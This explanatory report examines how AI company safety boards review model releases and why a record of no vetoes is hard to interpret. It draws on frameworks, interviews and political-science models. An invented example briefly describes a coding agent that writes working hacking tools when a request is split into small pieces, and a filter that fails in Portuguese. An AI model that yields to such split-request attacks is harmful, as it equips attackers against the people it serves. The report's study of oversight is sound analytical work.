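# Veto and escalation records of AI company safety boards and review committees

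## Which bodies review AI releases and what they can do

Companies that build large AI models usually have an internal group that reviews a new model before customers get it. The group reads test results, such as whether the model could break into a well-defended network or help a novice make a pathogen, then judges whether the safeguards are good enough and advises management. It may be made up of senior staff or be a committee of the board of directors. This report uses "safety body" for any committee, board or group that a company charges with reviewing the safety of its AI systems. Some safety bodies can delay or block a release, at least on paper.

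The companies publish rules for their safety bodies, so outsiders can find out roughly what these bodies may do. It is much harder to find out what they have done, and none of the large developers appears to have published a count of the releases that its safety body stopped. This gap matters because people rely on the bodies. For example, O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had made oversight by OpenAI's board committee a key part of their agreements on the company's new structure.

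A record with no vetoes is also ambiguous. It could come from a committee that nobody listens to, or from one whose standards developers already meet when they submit a model. Telling these cases apart requires fairly exact terms for what a safety body and a company can do to each other.

### Five acts and one invented release

- *Veto*: a safety body's decision that stops or delays a release or activity and that the company obeys.
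- *Modification*: a change to the system, its safeguards or its release plan that a safety body requires as a condition of approval.
- *Escalation*: the passing of an unresolved safety objection to a higher decision-maker.
- *Override*: a decision by management to proceed against a safety body's objection.
- *Bypass*: a release or activity that goes ahead without the review it was supposed to have.

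Suppose a company called Larkfield wants to launch a coding agent on 1 June. In April, its safety committee finds that the agent will write working hacking tools for anyone who splits the request into small pieces. The committee will approve the launch only if the developers add a filter that reads whole conversations, and they add one (a modification). In May, the committee tests the filter and finds that it fails in Portuguese. The developers reply that hardly any customers write in Portuguese, and the committee takes the dispute to the chief executive (an escalation). She leaves the decision to the committee, which refuses the June date (a veto), and Larkfield moves the launch to 1 July.

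By late June the filter works, but the committee now objects to a feature that lets the agent run overnight unsupervised. The chief executive hears the objection, thinks the risk is small and launches with the feature, which is an override. In August the sales department gives a large customer a version with the filter switched off. Larkfield's rules require a review of any such change, but nobody asks for one, so this is a bypass.

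The veto and the override both began with an objection, but the company responded differently. If Larkfield had launched on 1 June anyway, the committee's refusal would have ended in an override. To count vetoes, one therefore has to know both what the committee decided and what the company shipped, and when. Vetoes can also be hard to distinguish from modifications. If a required change takes a month to build, the launch slips by a month, as it would under a short veto. If the change takes two days, the launch happens on schedule and outsiders see an ordinary approval. A bypass may leave no trace in the committee's files, because the committee never received anything.

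### OpenAI's chain of review

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research.

The current text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 15 April 2025 and still seems to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions. In its introduction of the new document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI has since announced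 a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026, and in September the company still used the framework's thresholds to classify its model Astra in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI's rules require a review of every frontier model that the company plans to deploy externally, and OpenAI gives o3 as an example. The rules also cover agents that substantially extend the capability frontier, including significant ones deployed only internally, and big changes in how the company offers an existing model, such as releasing its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Smaller updates need review if their capabilities jump unexpectedly. If it is unclear whether the rules apply, the Safety Advisory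 Group (SAG), an internal group of safety leaders, makes the final decision.

Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report for the SAG. The framework has two danger thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and one at the Critical level makes a new kind of threat possible. The SAG can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, or find that it hasn't and recommend nothing further. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which means evidence that takes longer to gather, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.

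If safeguards are necessary, a Safeguards Report follows. It should list the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works and the remaining risk. The SAG weighs this against the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. The standard a model has to meet can therefore change between submissions.

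At this point the SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different conditions for the release. None of these options is a flat recommendation against release. The process is designed so that the SAG objects by proposing changes, which means it could find real problems regularly without ever issuing a veto. OpenAI adds that the group will try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

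The framework is stricter about Critical models, requiring OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But this rule applies only once a model is found to be Critical, and that finding goes through the same people as the framework's other decisions.

The SAG's recommendation then goes to management, which the framework calls "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Management "can approve or reject these recommendations" and is responsible for "making all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". The rules allow management to override the SAG by launching even if the SAG calls the safeguards inadequate.

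OpenAI says that "OpenAI Leadership can also make decisions without the SAG's participation", so the SAG cannot "filibuster". That word suggests the clause is meant to stop the SAG from blocking a launch by never finishing its review. But management does not have to show that the SAG is late, and the clause does not require it to tell the board.

An appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) a review of every covered deployment, but also lets management decide without one. A release that skipped the SAG would therefore arguably break no rule. It still makes sense to count such a release as a bypass, since the review is part of the normal procedure, while noting that management had permission to proceed without it.

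Management also appoints the SAG's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The SAG may still give frank advice, since a chief executive who wants it can appoint frank people. But the group cannot hold a release on its own, so its influence depends on whether management listens.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI board, sits above management. It gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports and information. The full board has the strongest power in the framework, which is to "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action".

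Accounts of the SSC's power differ slightly. O'Brien describes a four-person panel that can halt a release it finds unsafe. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, told him that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", which is weaker than ordering them. The difference may be small in practice because the committee's members also sit on OpenAI's nonprofit board, and a chief executive who refused their request could expect the board to respond. However, the four members may not be a majority of that board.

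The more serious limit is that the framework doesn't require a release to wait for the SSC's approval, or automatically send the committee recommendations that management has rejected. The committee learns of a rejected recommendation only if it checks or someone tells it. Employees can raise concerns about breaches of the framework through a separate channel, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate their reports.

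The SSC's interests are wider than the SAG's work under the framework. Kolter told O'Brien that they include "the entire swath of safety and security issues", among them chatbots' effects on people's mental health, which would rarely meet the framework's threshold of severe harm. OpenAI notes in the governance framework that the board of its Irish subsidiary also provides oversight for European purposes.

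OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, gives a newer and slightly looser description. In it, a model moves from research through internal use to public release, with a safety review before it advances. The company "may" take its determinations to the SAG, and the SSC oversees them. If "may" is deliberate, SAG review has become optional in cases where the 2025 text assigned it. But one word in an explanatory post is weak evidence that the procedure has changed.

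OpenAI (2025), in an update for the Paris AI summit, described a preparedness team that identified, forecast and quantified dangerous capabilities. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July 2026; OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The SAG depends heavily on reports from staff, so a weaker testing team would weaken the SAG even if its formal powers stayed the same.

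### The equivalent bodies at four other companies

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta had published comparable frameworks by early 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so the powers described in the 2025 versions may have changed.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, staff wrote reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee responsible for making sure the company follows the policy, then jointly made the final determination. The officer's duties included approving deployment decisions, so on a natural reading either of the two could hold a release by withholding agreement. If they decided to proceed with a model that needed this determination, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, before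 going ahead. Neither the board nor the trust had a formal vote on the individual release.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 relied on councils such as the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. When a model had reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, developers prepared a safety case (a written argument that the risks are acceptable), and the model could not be generally released until the appropriate governance body found the case adequate. On paper, this body has more power than the SAG, which only advises. It was unclear whether senior executives could overrule the body.

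Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also of February 2025, the executives in charge of the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, made the final decision to approve or stop a release. Staff sent them the test results with a recommendation on deployment. Microsoft and OpenAI had also shared a Deployment Safety Board, which was responsible for reviewing models before deployment.

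Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, research and product teams assessed the risk that remained after safeguards, with help from reviewers in other fields where necessary. A leadership team, which had the power to stop a release, then approved it, asked for more testing or required further safeguards.

The word "override" fits Microsoft and Meta poorly because it means management overruling a safety body, and at these two companies the people who could refuse a release were themselves management. An executive could disagree with the staff who wrote the assessment, but the published procedure included no separate committee that could object.

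### Three kinds of silence

In the interview that O'Brien published in November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the SSC had ever had to halt or mitigate a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He does not appear to have answered publicly since. When OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, the company's head of safety systems gave the explanation reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

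Kolter's refusal covers modifications as well as vetoes. It is very weak evidence of how many there have been, because a chair who keeps proceedings confidential would give the same answer whatever the number. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that the company's new safety commitments could be "a really big deal" or just words on paper. He thought it was too early to know which.

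A company that reports no vetoes may have published a count of zero, kept a count without disclosing it, or kept no count. Outsiders can compare a published zero with the number of models the body reviewed. If no count is kept, objections come up in meetings and chat threads, developers fix the problem, and a year later nobody could say how many objections there were. Outsiders cannot tell an undisclosed count from a missing one unless the company has explained what it records.

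OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to documenting the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the group's "decision and reasoning". If OpenAI does this, someone with access to the files could count the SAG's objections. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. For major deployments, OpenAI is to publish its reasoning for the decision, but it doesn't promise to include the SAG's recommendation. An employee could therefore detect some overrides by comparing the recommendation with the product, but an outsider usually couldn't.

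OpenAI's record is therefore an undisclosed count. For the SAG, this conclusion rests on that promise, and for the SSC, on Kolter's answer, though confidential proceedings do not guarantee an orderly tally. The record is weaker on overrides because neither framework specifically commits OpenAI to recording that management rejected a SAG recommendation. The closest commitment is in the governance framework, where OpenAI promises to document why a model's risks are acceptable, as informed by recommendations from the SAG and outside experts "as available and appropriate". Those justifications could be complete and still not show that the SAG had disagreed.

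Anthropic probably also has an undisclosed count of refusals, because its 2025 policy required written reports and a definite decision by two named officers. Microsoft probably has one too, because its executives received a documented recommendation and had to approve or refuse it. Google DeepMind's and Meta's 2025 frameworks described who reviews and who approves a model, but that does not show whether anyone keeps a list of refusals. Their counts are therefore best labelled "undisclosed or not kept".

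## Three readings of a body that has never vetoed a release

No outsider has established that any large AI company's safety body has never vetoed a release. If one of these companies' files did show no vetoes, some people would take this as proof that the body has no power. Others would say that it gets its way long before anyone needs a veto. A third group would say that a count of vetoes can't settle whether the body has power.

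Hardly anyone seems to have defended these positions in print about AI release committees. The nearest evidence comes from interviews with people who work on AI ethics and risk inside technology companies, hospitals and banks. They mostly deal with problems such as biased algorithms, so their experience may not fully apply to a group that assesses whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

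### The review is for show

On this view, an empty record is to be expected given how companies set up their safety bodies. OpenAI's management appoints the SAG's members and can reject their advice. The SSC is better placed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left it in 2024, which observers saw as making it more independent, according to Fortune (2025). But OpenAI says the committee shares its power to delay releases with the full board, and that the company's leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations. The committee therefore gets its information about a model largely from the people it is supposed to check.

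The theory behind this view comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued that organisations adopt the formal structures outsiders expect of them while their daily work carries on much as before. They called this gap "decoupling". *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a school whose principal introduces a reform to improve teaching but rarely visits classrooms to check on it. The school gets credit for the reform whether or not teachers follow it.

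This can happen without anyone lying. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) quotes Meyer and Rowan's remark that such activity has "ritual significance: it maintains appearances and validates an organization". The paper adds that people inside the organisation may believe in it too, especially if nobody properly tracks the results.

The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman made a similar argument about American employers, which set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures after the civil rights laws of the 1960s. She called these "symbolic structures" because they showed that an employer took the law seriously whether or not they changed how it treated anyone. Ahlawat and colleagues report that the legal scholar Ari Waldman reached a harsher conclusion about privacy staff at technology companies, whose work he thought ended up serving the surveillance it was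 meant to restrain. He found that the companies produced a lot of documentation while limiting the staff's contact with product teams.

Decoupling can take two forms. A company may promise a review and not carry it out, or it may carry out the review faithfully and release the same product it would have released without it. Ali and colleagues cite work by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell suggesting that the second form has become more common. The public now treats an ignored policy as a moral failure, so companies have reason to follow their policies even when the policies achieve little. Bromley and Powell also expect to see more of the second form where results are hard to measure, as they are when the aim is to prevent disasters. A safety body in this position could be staffed by honest people who work hard, and its record would show neither a bypass nor a veto.

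Ali and her colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and found that product managers held the power. Leadership set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and ethics staff met resistance when their advice threatened a date. One interviewee, identified as Sam, said that nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams would tell her they had no time because they had to launch. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of somebody's product. An earlier survey they cite found that 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that clients didn't implement, though one ignored recommendation in a career would be enough for an auditor to be counted.

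Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, come closest to stating the whole position, although their subject is the military use of AI research. They argue that ethics review without authority to refuse mostly serves an institution's reputation. One result is what they call "laundering", in which people document that they gave a risk due consideration instead of changing the decision.

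They support this with a small mathematical model. Suppose *n* actors share responsibility for stopping a harmful use. Each has 1/*n* of the responsibility, and they coordinate with probability αⁿ⁻¹, where α is the chance of coordination per actor. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then αⁿ⁻¹/*n*, or about 13% with the paper's default values of α = 0.95 and *n* = 6. The model assumes that this share is 100% with a binding veto, so it provides no evidence that vetoes work, though it does give a reason to worry about long chains of advisers.

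This argument also doesn't apply to every body with an empty record, because Sahoo and colleagues object to bodies that have no authority to refuse. Their objection fits the SAG fairly well. It fits the SSC less well, since the SSC shares in an authority to delay releases, and the paper doesn't claim that an unused authority is worthless.

The sceptics' best documentary evidence concerns that formal authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria that it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

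Where the companies kept their discretion matters more for this dispute than their total scores. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and executives usually have the final say. OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory committee, the SAG, but only 50% for its ability to challenge management, partly because management can decide without it. No company scored higher on challenge, and seven of the twelve scored 10% or less. Seven companies, including OpenAI, scored zero for internal audit.

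Some commitments have become vaguer. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might review a model, and the third replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues also note that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, although it explained its reasons at length.

A company that copied its peers' best practice on every point of governance would score 75%, but the median company scores 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may have failed to adopt known practices, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. If that's right, AI companies could give their reviewers more independence and have mostly not done so.

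But the assessment covers documents, which it says may not reflect practice. A company that publishes very little could have a strong committee. The assessment also says that flexible wording may be appropriate if a framework is meant to help a company learn, and more troubling if outsiders want to hold the company to it. A chief executive who can reject the SAG's advice may also have accepted it every time.

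The interview studies don't fully support the bleak conclusion either. Ali and colleagues call the "ethics washing" interpretation overly simplistic because ethics workers sometimes got products changed, usually by finding allies and persuading people. Ahlawat and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people in similar jobs, found that staff could push changes through when they presented a problem as a matter of regulation or product quality, but warn that other concerns tend to go unaddressed. Severe misuse seems to fit both categories, since a model that helps criminals break into banks is a legal problem and a bad product. Reviewers who look for such risks may therefore have more leverage than a fairness team does.

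### The work happens before the review

A safety body that does its job well would rarely veto a release, because a veto in the last week means that every earlier step failed. Developers have spent months building a model with a serious fault, either because nobody warned them or because they didn't listen, and the company has booked a launch before the reviewers find the problem. A veto may well be the right decision at that point. No author seems to have made this argument about AI releases explicitly, but it follows naturally from what many reviewers say about their work.

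One reading attributes the lack of vetoes to upstream influence, meaning the changes developers make before formal review because they expect the safety body to demand them. At Larkfield, the invented company with the coding agent, developers might have built a filter that worked in Portuguese from the start if the committee was known for testing filters in several languages. The committee would have approved it in May, and the files would contain no veto and perhaps no modification.

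The most useful evidence on how such committees operate comes from Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort's *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024). They interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight described an algorithm review board, the study's term for a committee that oversees how an organisation develops and uses algorithms.

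Some of these boards reviewed a project at several checkpoints, gave the developers feedback each time, and could approve it with conditions. Several interviewees stressed that the board should be involved from the planning stage. In finance, a low-risk approval could be almost instant, and a complicated one took two weeks to a month. One health organisation's process could last more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. By the end of such a process, everyone presumably knows what the board thinks, so a last-minute refusal would be strange.

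Interviewees in the other studies give compatible accounts. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had good experiences when they saw a product at the design stage, when their suggestions could still shape it. When teams came to them after training a model, there was a scramble to fix problems before the deadline, if a fix was feasible at all. Ahlawat and colleagues describe release reviews that began as optional, with ethics staff "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part. The reviews later became compulsory with leadership's support, after the teams had got used to them.

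Five of the eight boards, two in finance and three in health, could decide whether a project went ahead. The finance boards worked by consensus. Of these three health boards, one took a majority vote, one needed a unanimous vote, and one left the decision to its co-chairs. The three boards without this power were the remaining health board, the only government board and the only technology board. The sample is small, and one technology board may not be typical. Still, the boards with this power were all in sectors that Hadley and colleagues describe as already having a strong regulatory culture, which AI developers may lack.

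The power to refuse may also matter to the early, cooperative work with developers. Six of the 17 interviewees named the enforcement of responsibility as a challenge, and the study found it especially serious where the board couldn't make the final decision. Developers have more reason to accept an early suggestion if the person making it can stop them later. If influence works this way, the SAG's influence depends partly on the company's management or board, since it needs them to stop a release.

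Almost all the interviewees struggled to define success for a review board. One thought that not being sued might count. Some organisations tracked the number of reviews, approvals or registered tools, but nobody could name a level that counted as good. One board recorded the issues it caught before deployment, and another recorded the outcomes of its reviews. One of the finance boards tracked how many of its findings were overdue for a fix, while the other judged itself by the absence of public failures.

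Hadley and colleagues blame this partly on the "invisibility of preventative success". A reviewer who prevents an accident has nothing to point to afterwards. This also hurts the reviewers, because companies often judge staff by how much code they write or how efficiently they work. One interviewee said that responsible-AI teams are often among the first to lose their jobs.

This could explain why an influential body has little to show, but a body with no influence could give the same explanation. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company, whom they call Siva, and asked whether he had ever consulted its fairness team. He said he hadn't needed to, because launches were reviewed, the company was well managed, and "issues like that rarely surface". Academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias, including in his part of the business.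 A defender of early review would explain the lack of reported problems as Siva did, but the fairness team had played no part in his work.

Reviewers and developers may also get along because the reviewers hold back. One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that she had to keep good relations with engineers, so she could ask them for things, but not too often. Reviewers in her position may learn which requests will annoy people and stop making them. Developers would then see very few objections, and the reviewers might honestly report that cooperation was excellent. A lack of conflict can therefore result from developers building what they expect reviewers to want, or from reviewers asking only for what they expect developers to accept.

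So the case for early influence needs evidence about review bodies at AI companies. The boards in health and finance show only that a review body can work this way.

### The veto count is the wrong measure

If both explanations fit an empty record, perhaps people should look at the products instead of arguing about the record. Ahlawat and colleagues took a similar approach, asking separately whether companies had adopted ethics practices, such as release procedures and documentation, and whether those practices changed any products. Staff often got the practices adopted but had much less success changing products, so an observer who saw only the procedures would have overestimated their effect.

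A veto count has a similar and arguably worse weakness. It covers only the few cases in which a problem remained until the final decision, the reviewers objected, and management yielded. It leaves out the filter the developers added in March and the objection a reviewer decided not to raise.

Several authors want better evidence but stop short of calling veto counts useless. Hadley and colleagues call for clearer measures of what review boards accomplish. Stelling and colleagues suggest that researchers compare companies' written commitments with their practice, using model reports, case studies or interviews. Sahoo and colleagues want researchers to document and analyse real veto decisions so that later bodies have precedents. Their request is in some tension with the idea of ignoring vetoes, although studying why someone refused a project and what happened next is very different from counting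 refusals.

Someone who thinks the bodies are for show could reply that the number of vetoes is still informative. If reviewers once stopped a launch that management wanted, and management obeyed, they had real power at least that time. A withdrawn release is weaker evidence, because management may have wanted the withdrawal too. A body that could point to a clear veto would have an easier time with its critics.

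A more practical objection is that the company holds the evidence. If outsiders must suspend judgement until they can see how products changed, a company can keep the benefit of the doubt by publishing nothing. The attorneys general may already have given OpenAI that benefit. According to Fortune, Kolter, who chairs the SSC, said the company's agreements with them largely confirm the powers his committee already had. So the officials seem to have accepted those powers as adequate without any public record of their use.

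Other measures can also go wrong. In the study by Ali and colleagues, companies pressed ethics workers for numbers, and some of the workers spent time looking for ways to measure fairness when they could have been improving products. Engineers who received a fairness toolkit would ask what score they had to reach, and often there was no sensible answer. A safety body that had to report how many changes it required could easily find trivial ones to require.

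Objections like these are reasons not to wait forever for better evidence, but they don't make a count of zero vetoes more informative. The published rules describe the SAG's dependence on management in some detail, while no comparable public evidence shows that developers at OpenAI changed a model because they expected the SAG to object. This leaves the defenders with more to prove, though the sceptics could still be wrong about how the SAG works in practice.

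### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about when reviewers get involved. If they first see the model a fortnight before a fixed launch date, they can do little except approve it or cause a crisis. If they see the plans while developers are still deciding what to build, and the date can move, they could plausibly influence the model early. The sceptics expect the first arrangement at most AI companies, and the defenders expect the second.

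Developers might have added some safeguards anyway. A team might add a misuse filter because it expects the SAG to insist on one, because a customer asked for one, or because the engineers thought it was a good idea. Only the first reason counts as upstream influence. The sceptics think models would look much the same if the safety body didn't exist.

It also matters how much the company gave up to make the changes. Reviewers at a company that cares only about appearances could still win many small concessions, such as an extra paragraph of documentation or a filter that takes two days to build. If the developers gave up a profitable feature or a month of sales, it is much harder to argue that the review is only for show.

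Open disputes between reviewers and management also help distinguish the two readings. If reviewers have real influence, management should give way at least some of the time when an objection is expensive to act on and the two sides are deadlocked. If the review is for show, management should win nearly all of these disputes, or reviewers should have stopped starting them. If a company has had no disputes at all, the question stays open until someone finds out whether its reviewers ever kept a serious concern to themselves.

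People who distrust the veto count expect that two companies with the same number of vetoes, including zero, could differ widely on all of these points. If companies with no vetoes nearly always had late reviews, silent reviewers and changes that took little effort, the count would be a better guide than they think.

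## Why zero vetoes is weak evidence either way

Before a safety body can veto anything, a developer has to submit a model with a fault that ought to stop it, the reviewers have to find the fault and object, and the company has to obey. Call the share of submissions that arrive with such a fault the fault rate, *u*. The objection rate, *d*, is the chance that the reviewers find the fault and object. The hold rate, *h*, is the chance that the company obeys the objection. Then

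veto rate = *u* × *d* × *h*

If 10% of submissions are faulty, reviewers object to 80% of those, and the company complies with half of those objections, then 4% of submissions end in a veto.

The formula multiplies the three numbers, so the veto rate is zero if any of them is zero. A company has no vetoes if its developers never submit a faulty model, however strict its reviewers are. It also has none if its reviewers skim the test results and miss every fault, or if its chief executive overrules every objection.

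The numbers don't have to reach zero for this to cause trouble. These three invented companies have the same veto rate:

| Why vetoes are rare | *u* | *d* | *h* | Vetoes per 1,000 submissions | Faulty releases per 1,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developers | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 16 | 4 |
| Inattentive reviewers | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 16 | 284 |
| Management ignores objections | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 16 | 284 |

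Each company has a 72% chance of getting through 20 reviews without a veto. But the companies with inattentive reviewers or dismissive managers release about 75 times as many faulty models as the one with careful developers.

### Developers who see the objection coming

The table treats *u* as a fact about the developers, but they know who will review their work and can adjust it accordingly. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this in the 1930s as the rule of anticipated reactions. His example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, who said in private that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought Crowe had forgotten that his colleagues asked almost every day how the public and Parliament would react, and avoided policies that would cause a row. The public therefore had a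 lot of influence even though it rarely had to force a reversal.

This is the same as upstream influence. But Friedrich's rule was more cautious than the story suggests. He took a visible reversal as a sign that whoever forced it probably influenced many other decisions too. The Venezuela dispute included such a reversal. A safety body with no vetoes hasn't forced one, so his rule gives no reason to think it is secretly powerful.

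A developer that expects a veto may fix a fault before the review, which lowers the veto count. Suppose a developer knows that its model has a fault. Fixing it before the review costs $2 million, a veto costs $10 million, and reviewers object to 80% of such faults. If *h* is the probability that an objection leads to a veto, submitting the model without the fix has an expected cost of 0.8 × *h* × 10, or 8*h*, million dollars. The developer therefore fixes the fault first when *h* is above 0.25.

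At *h* = 0, management ignores every objection, so the developer submits the faulty model and there are no vetoes. At *h* = 0.2, submitting the faulty model has an expected cost of 1.6, which is still less than the cost of fixing it. The developer therefore submits it, and vetoes stop 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of faulty submissions. At *h* = 1, the expected cost of submitting rises to 8, so the developer fixes every fault in advance and there are again no vetoes. A weaker body can therefore record more vetoes than a stronger one, even though the weaker body in this example lets 84% of faulty models through.

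Whether a developer fixes faults before review depends as much on how many faults reviewers catch as on whether management obeys the reviewers. If they caught only 15% of faults, the expected loss from submitting a faulty model would be at most 1.5, so the developer would submit it even to a body that management always obeyed. Timing also matters, because a developer who discovers the fault a week before launch might have to spend 9 to fix it, and would then submit the model unfixed even to the strongest body in the example.

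The sudden drop to no vetoes happens only because every fault costs the same to fix. If the costs are instead spread evenly between 0 and 10, a developer facing a weak body (*h* = 0.25) fixes the cheapest 20% of faults and submits the other 80%. Vetoes stop a fifth of those, which is 16% of all the faults. A developer facing a strong body (*h* = 1) fixes 80% and submits 20%, and vetoes stop four-fifths of those, which is again 16%. The two bodies have identical veto counts, but the weak one lets 64% of the original faults reach customers and the strong one lets through 4%.

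This version helps the sceptics a little. Some faults are expensive enough to fix that management would rather risk a veto, so a strong board should have to veto something now and then. Defenders of a long record with no vetoes would have to say that fixing a fault nearly always costs much less than a blocked launch. That's plausible for AI companies because a launch can be worth a great deal of money, but this also gives management a reason to ignore the board's objection.

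### Congress and the club behind the door

American political scientists had a similar argument about Congress and the agencies that regulate business. One popular theory was that the agencies did as they pleased. The evidence for it was that congressional committees rarely held hearings about the agencies, spent little time on their budgets and appointments, and often seemed to know little about their work.

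Weingast and Moran replied in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982) that a Congress in full control would look much the same. Its committees could reward an agency through the budget, influence the choice of its leaders and have staff monitor it informally. Hearings take a lot of effort, so committees would save them for agencies that got out of control. The better this "club behind the door" worked, the less often anyone would see it. Theories that predict the same evidence are observationally equivalent, so collecting more of it can't settle which is right.

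So Weingast and Moran looked instead at the mix of cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. If Congress controlled the FTC, the mix should have changed with the views of the senators on its oversight subcommittee. Weingast and Moran measured those views with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group. Between 1964 and 1976, higher ratings on the subcommittee went with a larger share of cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protects small businesses.

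In 1979 the Senate did hold hearings. Senators attacked the FTC in public, and over the next two years Congress halted its most controversial investigations. Weingast and Moran argued that this happened because the subcommittee overseeing the FTC suddenly wanted something different, not because Congress was finally catching up with an agency that had ignored it for years, as many people thought. After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members in 1977 had served on it the year before, and its average rating fell from 57 to 26 over the next two years. The FTC was still pursuing work that the previous members had encouraged. On this account, Congress had controlled the agency closely during the quiet years.

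The same could happen at an AI company. If a safety body got new members or adopted a stricter standard, it might issue several vetoes in a few months because developers had built their models to meet the old standard. Vetoes would then become less frequent, even though the body still had as much power as before.

The political scientist Terry Moe disputed the FTC findings in 1987, along with the fuller statistical version in Weingast and Moran's *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (1983). According to Wikisum's *Moe*, an anonymous set of student notes on his article, Moe thought the statistical results were spurious. He argued that President Nixon's appointees had turned the FTC towards consumer activism while Congress mostly went along. He also complained that the theory assumed congressional control and then showed how it might work, which proves only that control is possible.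 The same complaint applies to anyone who infers from an empty veto record that developers must be fixing faults in advance.

Other work on Congress suggests the truth varies from case to case. McGrath (2012), in *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control*, concludes that hearings might sometimes, but not always, be unnecessary for control. *Congress in the Administrative State* attributes their effect to an implicit threat of legislation if the agency doesn't change its behaviour. An agency that thought Congress would never pass such a law would have little reason to worry about a hearing. For a safety body, the equivalent of that threat is what developers believe *h* to be.

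Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, allowed for the possibility that visible oversight is most common where Congress has failed to get its way. They asked federal executives how much influence Congress and the White House had over their agencies' policies, rather than counting hearings, and 2,225 people from 128 agencies and bureaus gave at least partial answers. Executives would know if they had dropped an idea because a committee would hate it, even if the committee never heard about it. They reported that Congress had less influence relative to the president when more committees were involved with an agency. Adding overseers therefore didn't seem to add control, though perceived influence is an imperfect measure of actual influence.

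### Why presidents veto bills at all

Charles Cameron and other political scientists have studied American presidents to learn why vetoes happen even though both sides can often see them coming. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) sets out a basic model in which Congress proposes a bill and the president signs or vetoes it. If Congress knows exactly what the president will accept, it passes the bill it likes best among those he would sign. In that case vetoes never occur, but the president's power to veto still changes the law.

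In one of their numerical examples, policies lie on a scale from 0 to 1, with the current law at 0 and Congress's favourite policy at 1. A cautious president whose ideal is 0.25 will sign anything up to 0.5, because 0.5 is no further from his ideal than the current law is. A bolder president whose ideal is 0.6 will sign even 1. If Congress knows which president it faces, it passes 0.5 for the cautious one or 1 for the bolder one, and he signs.

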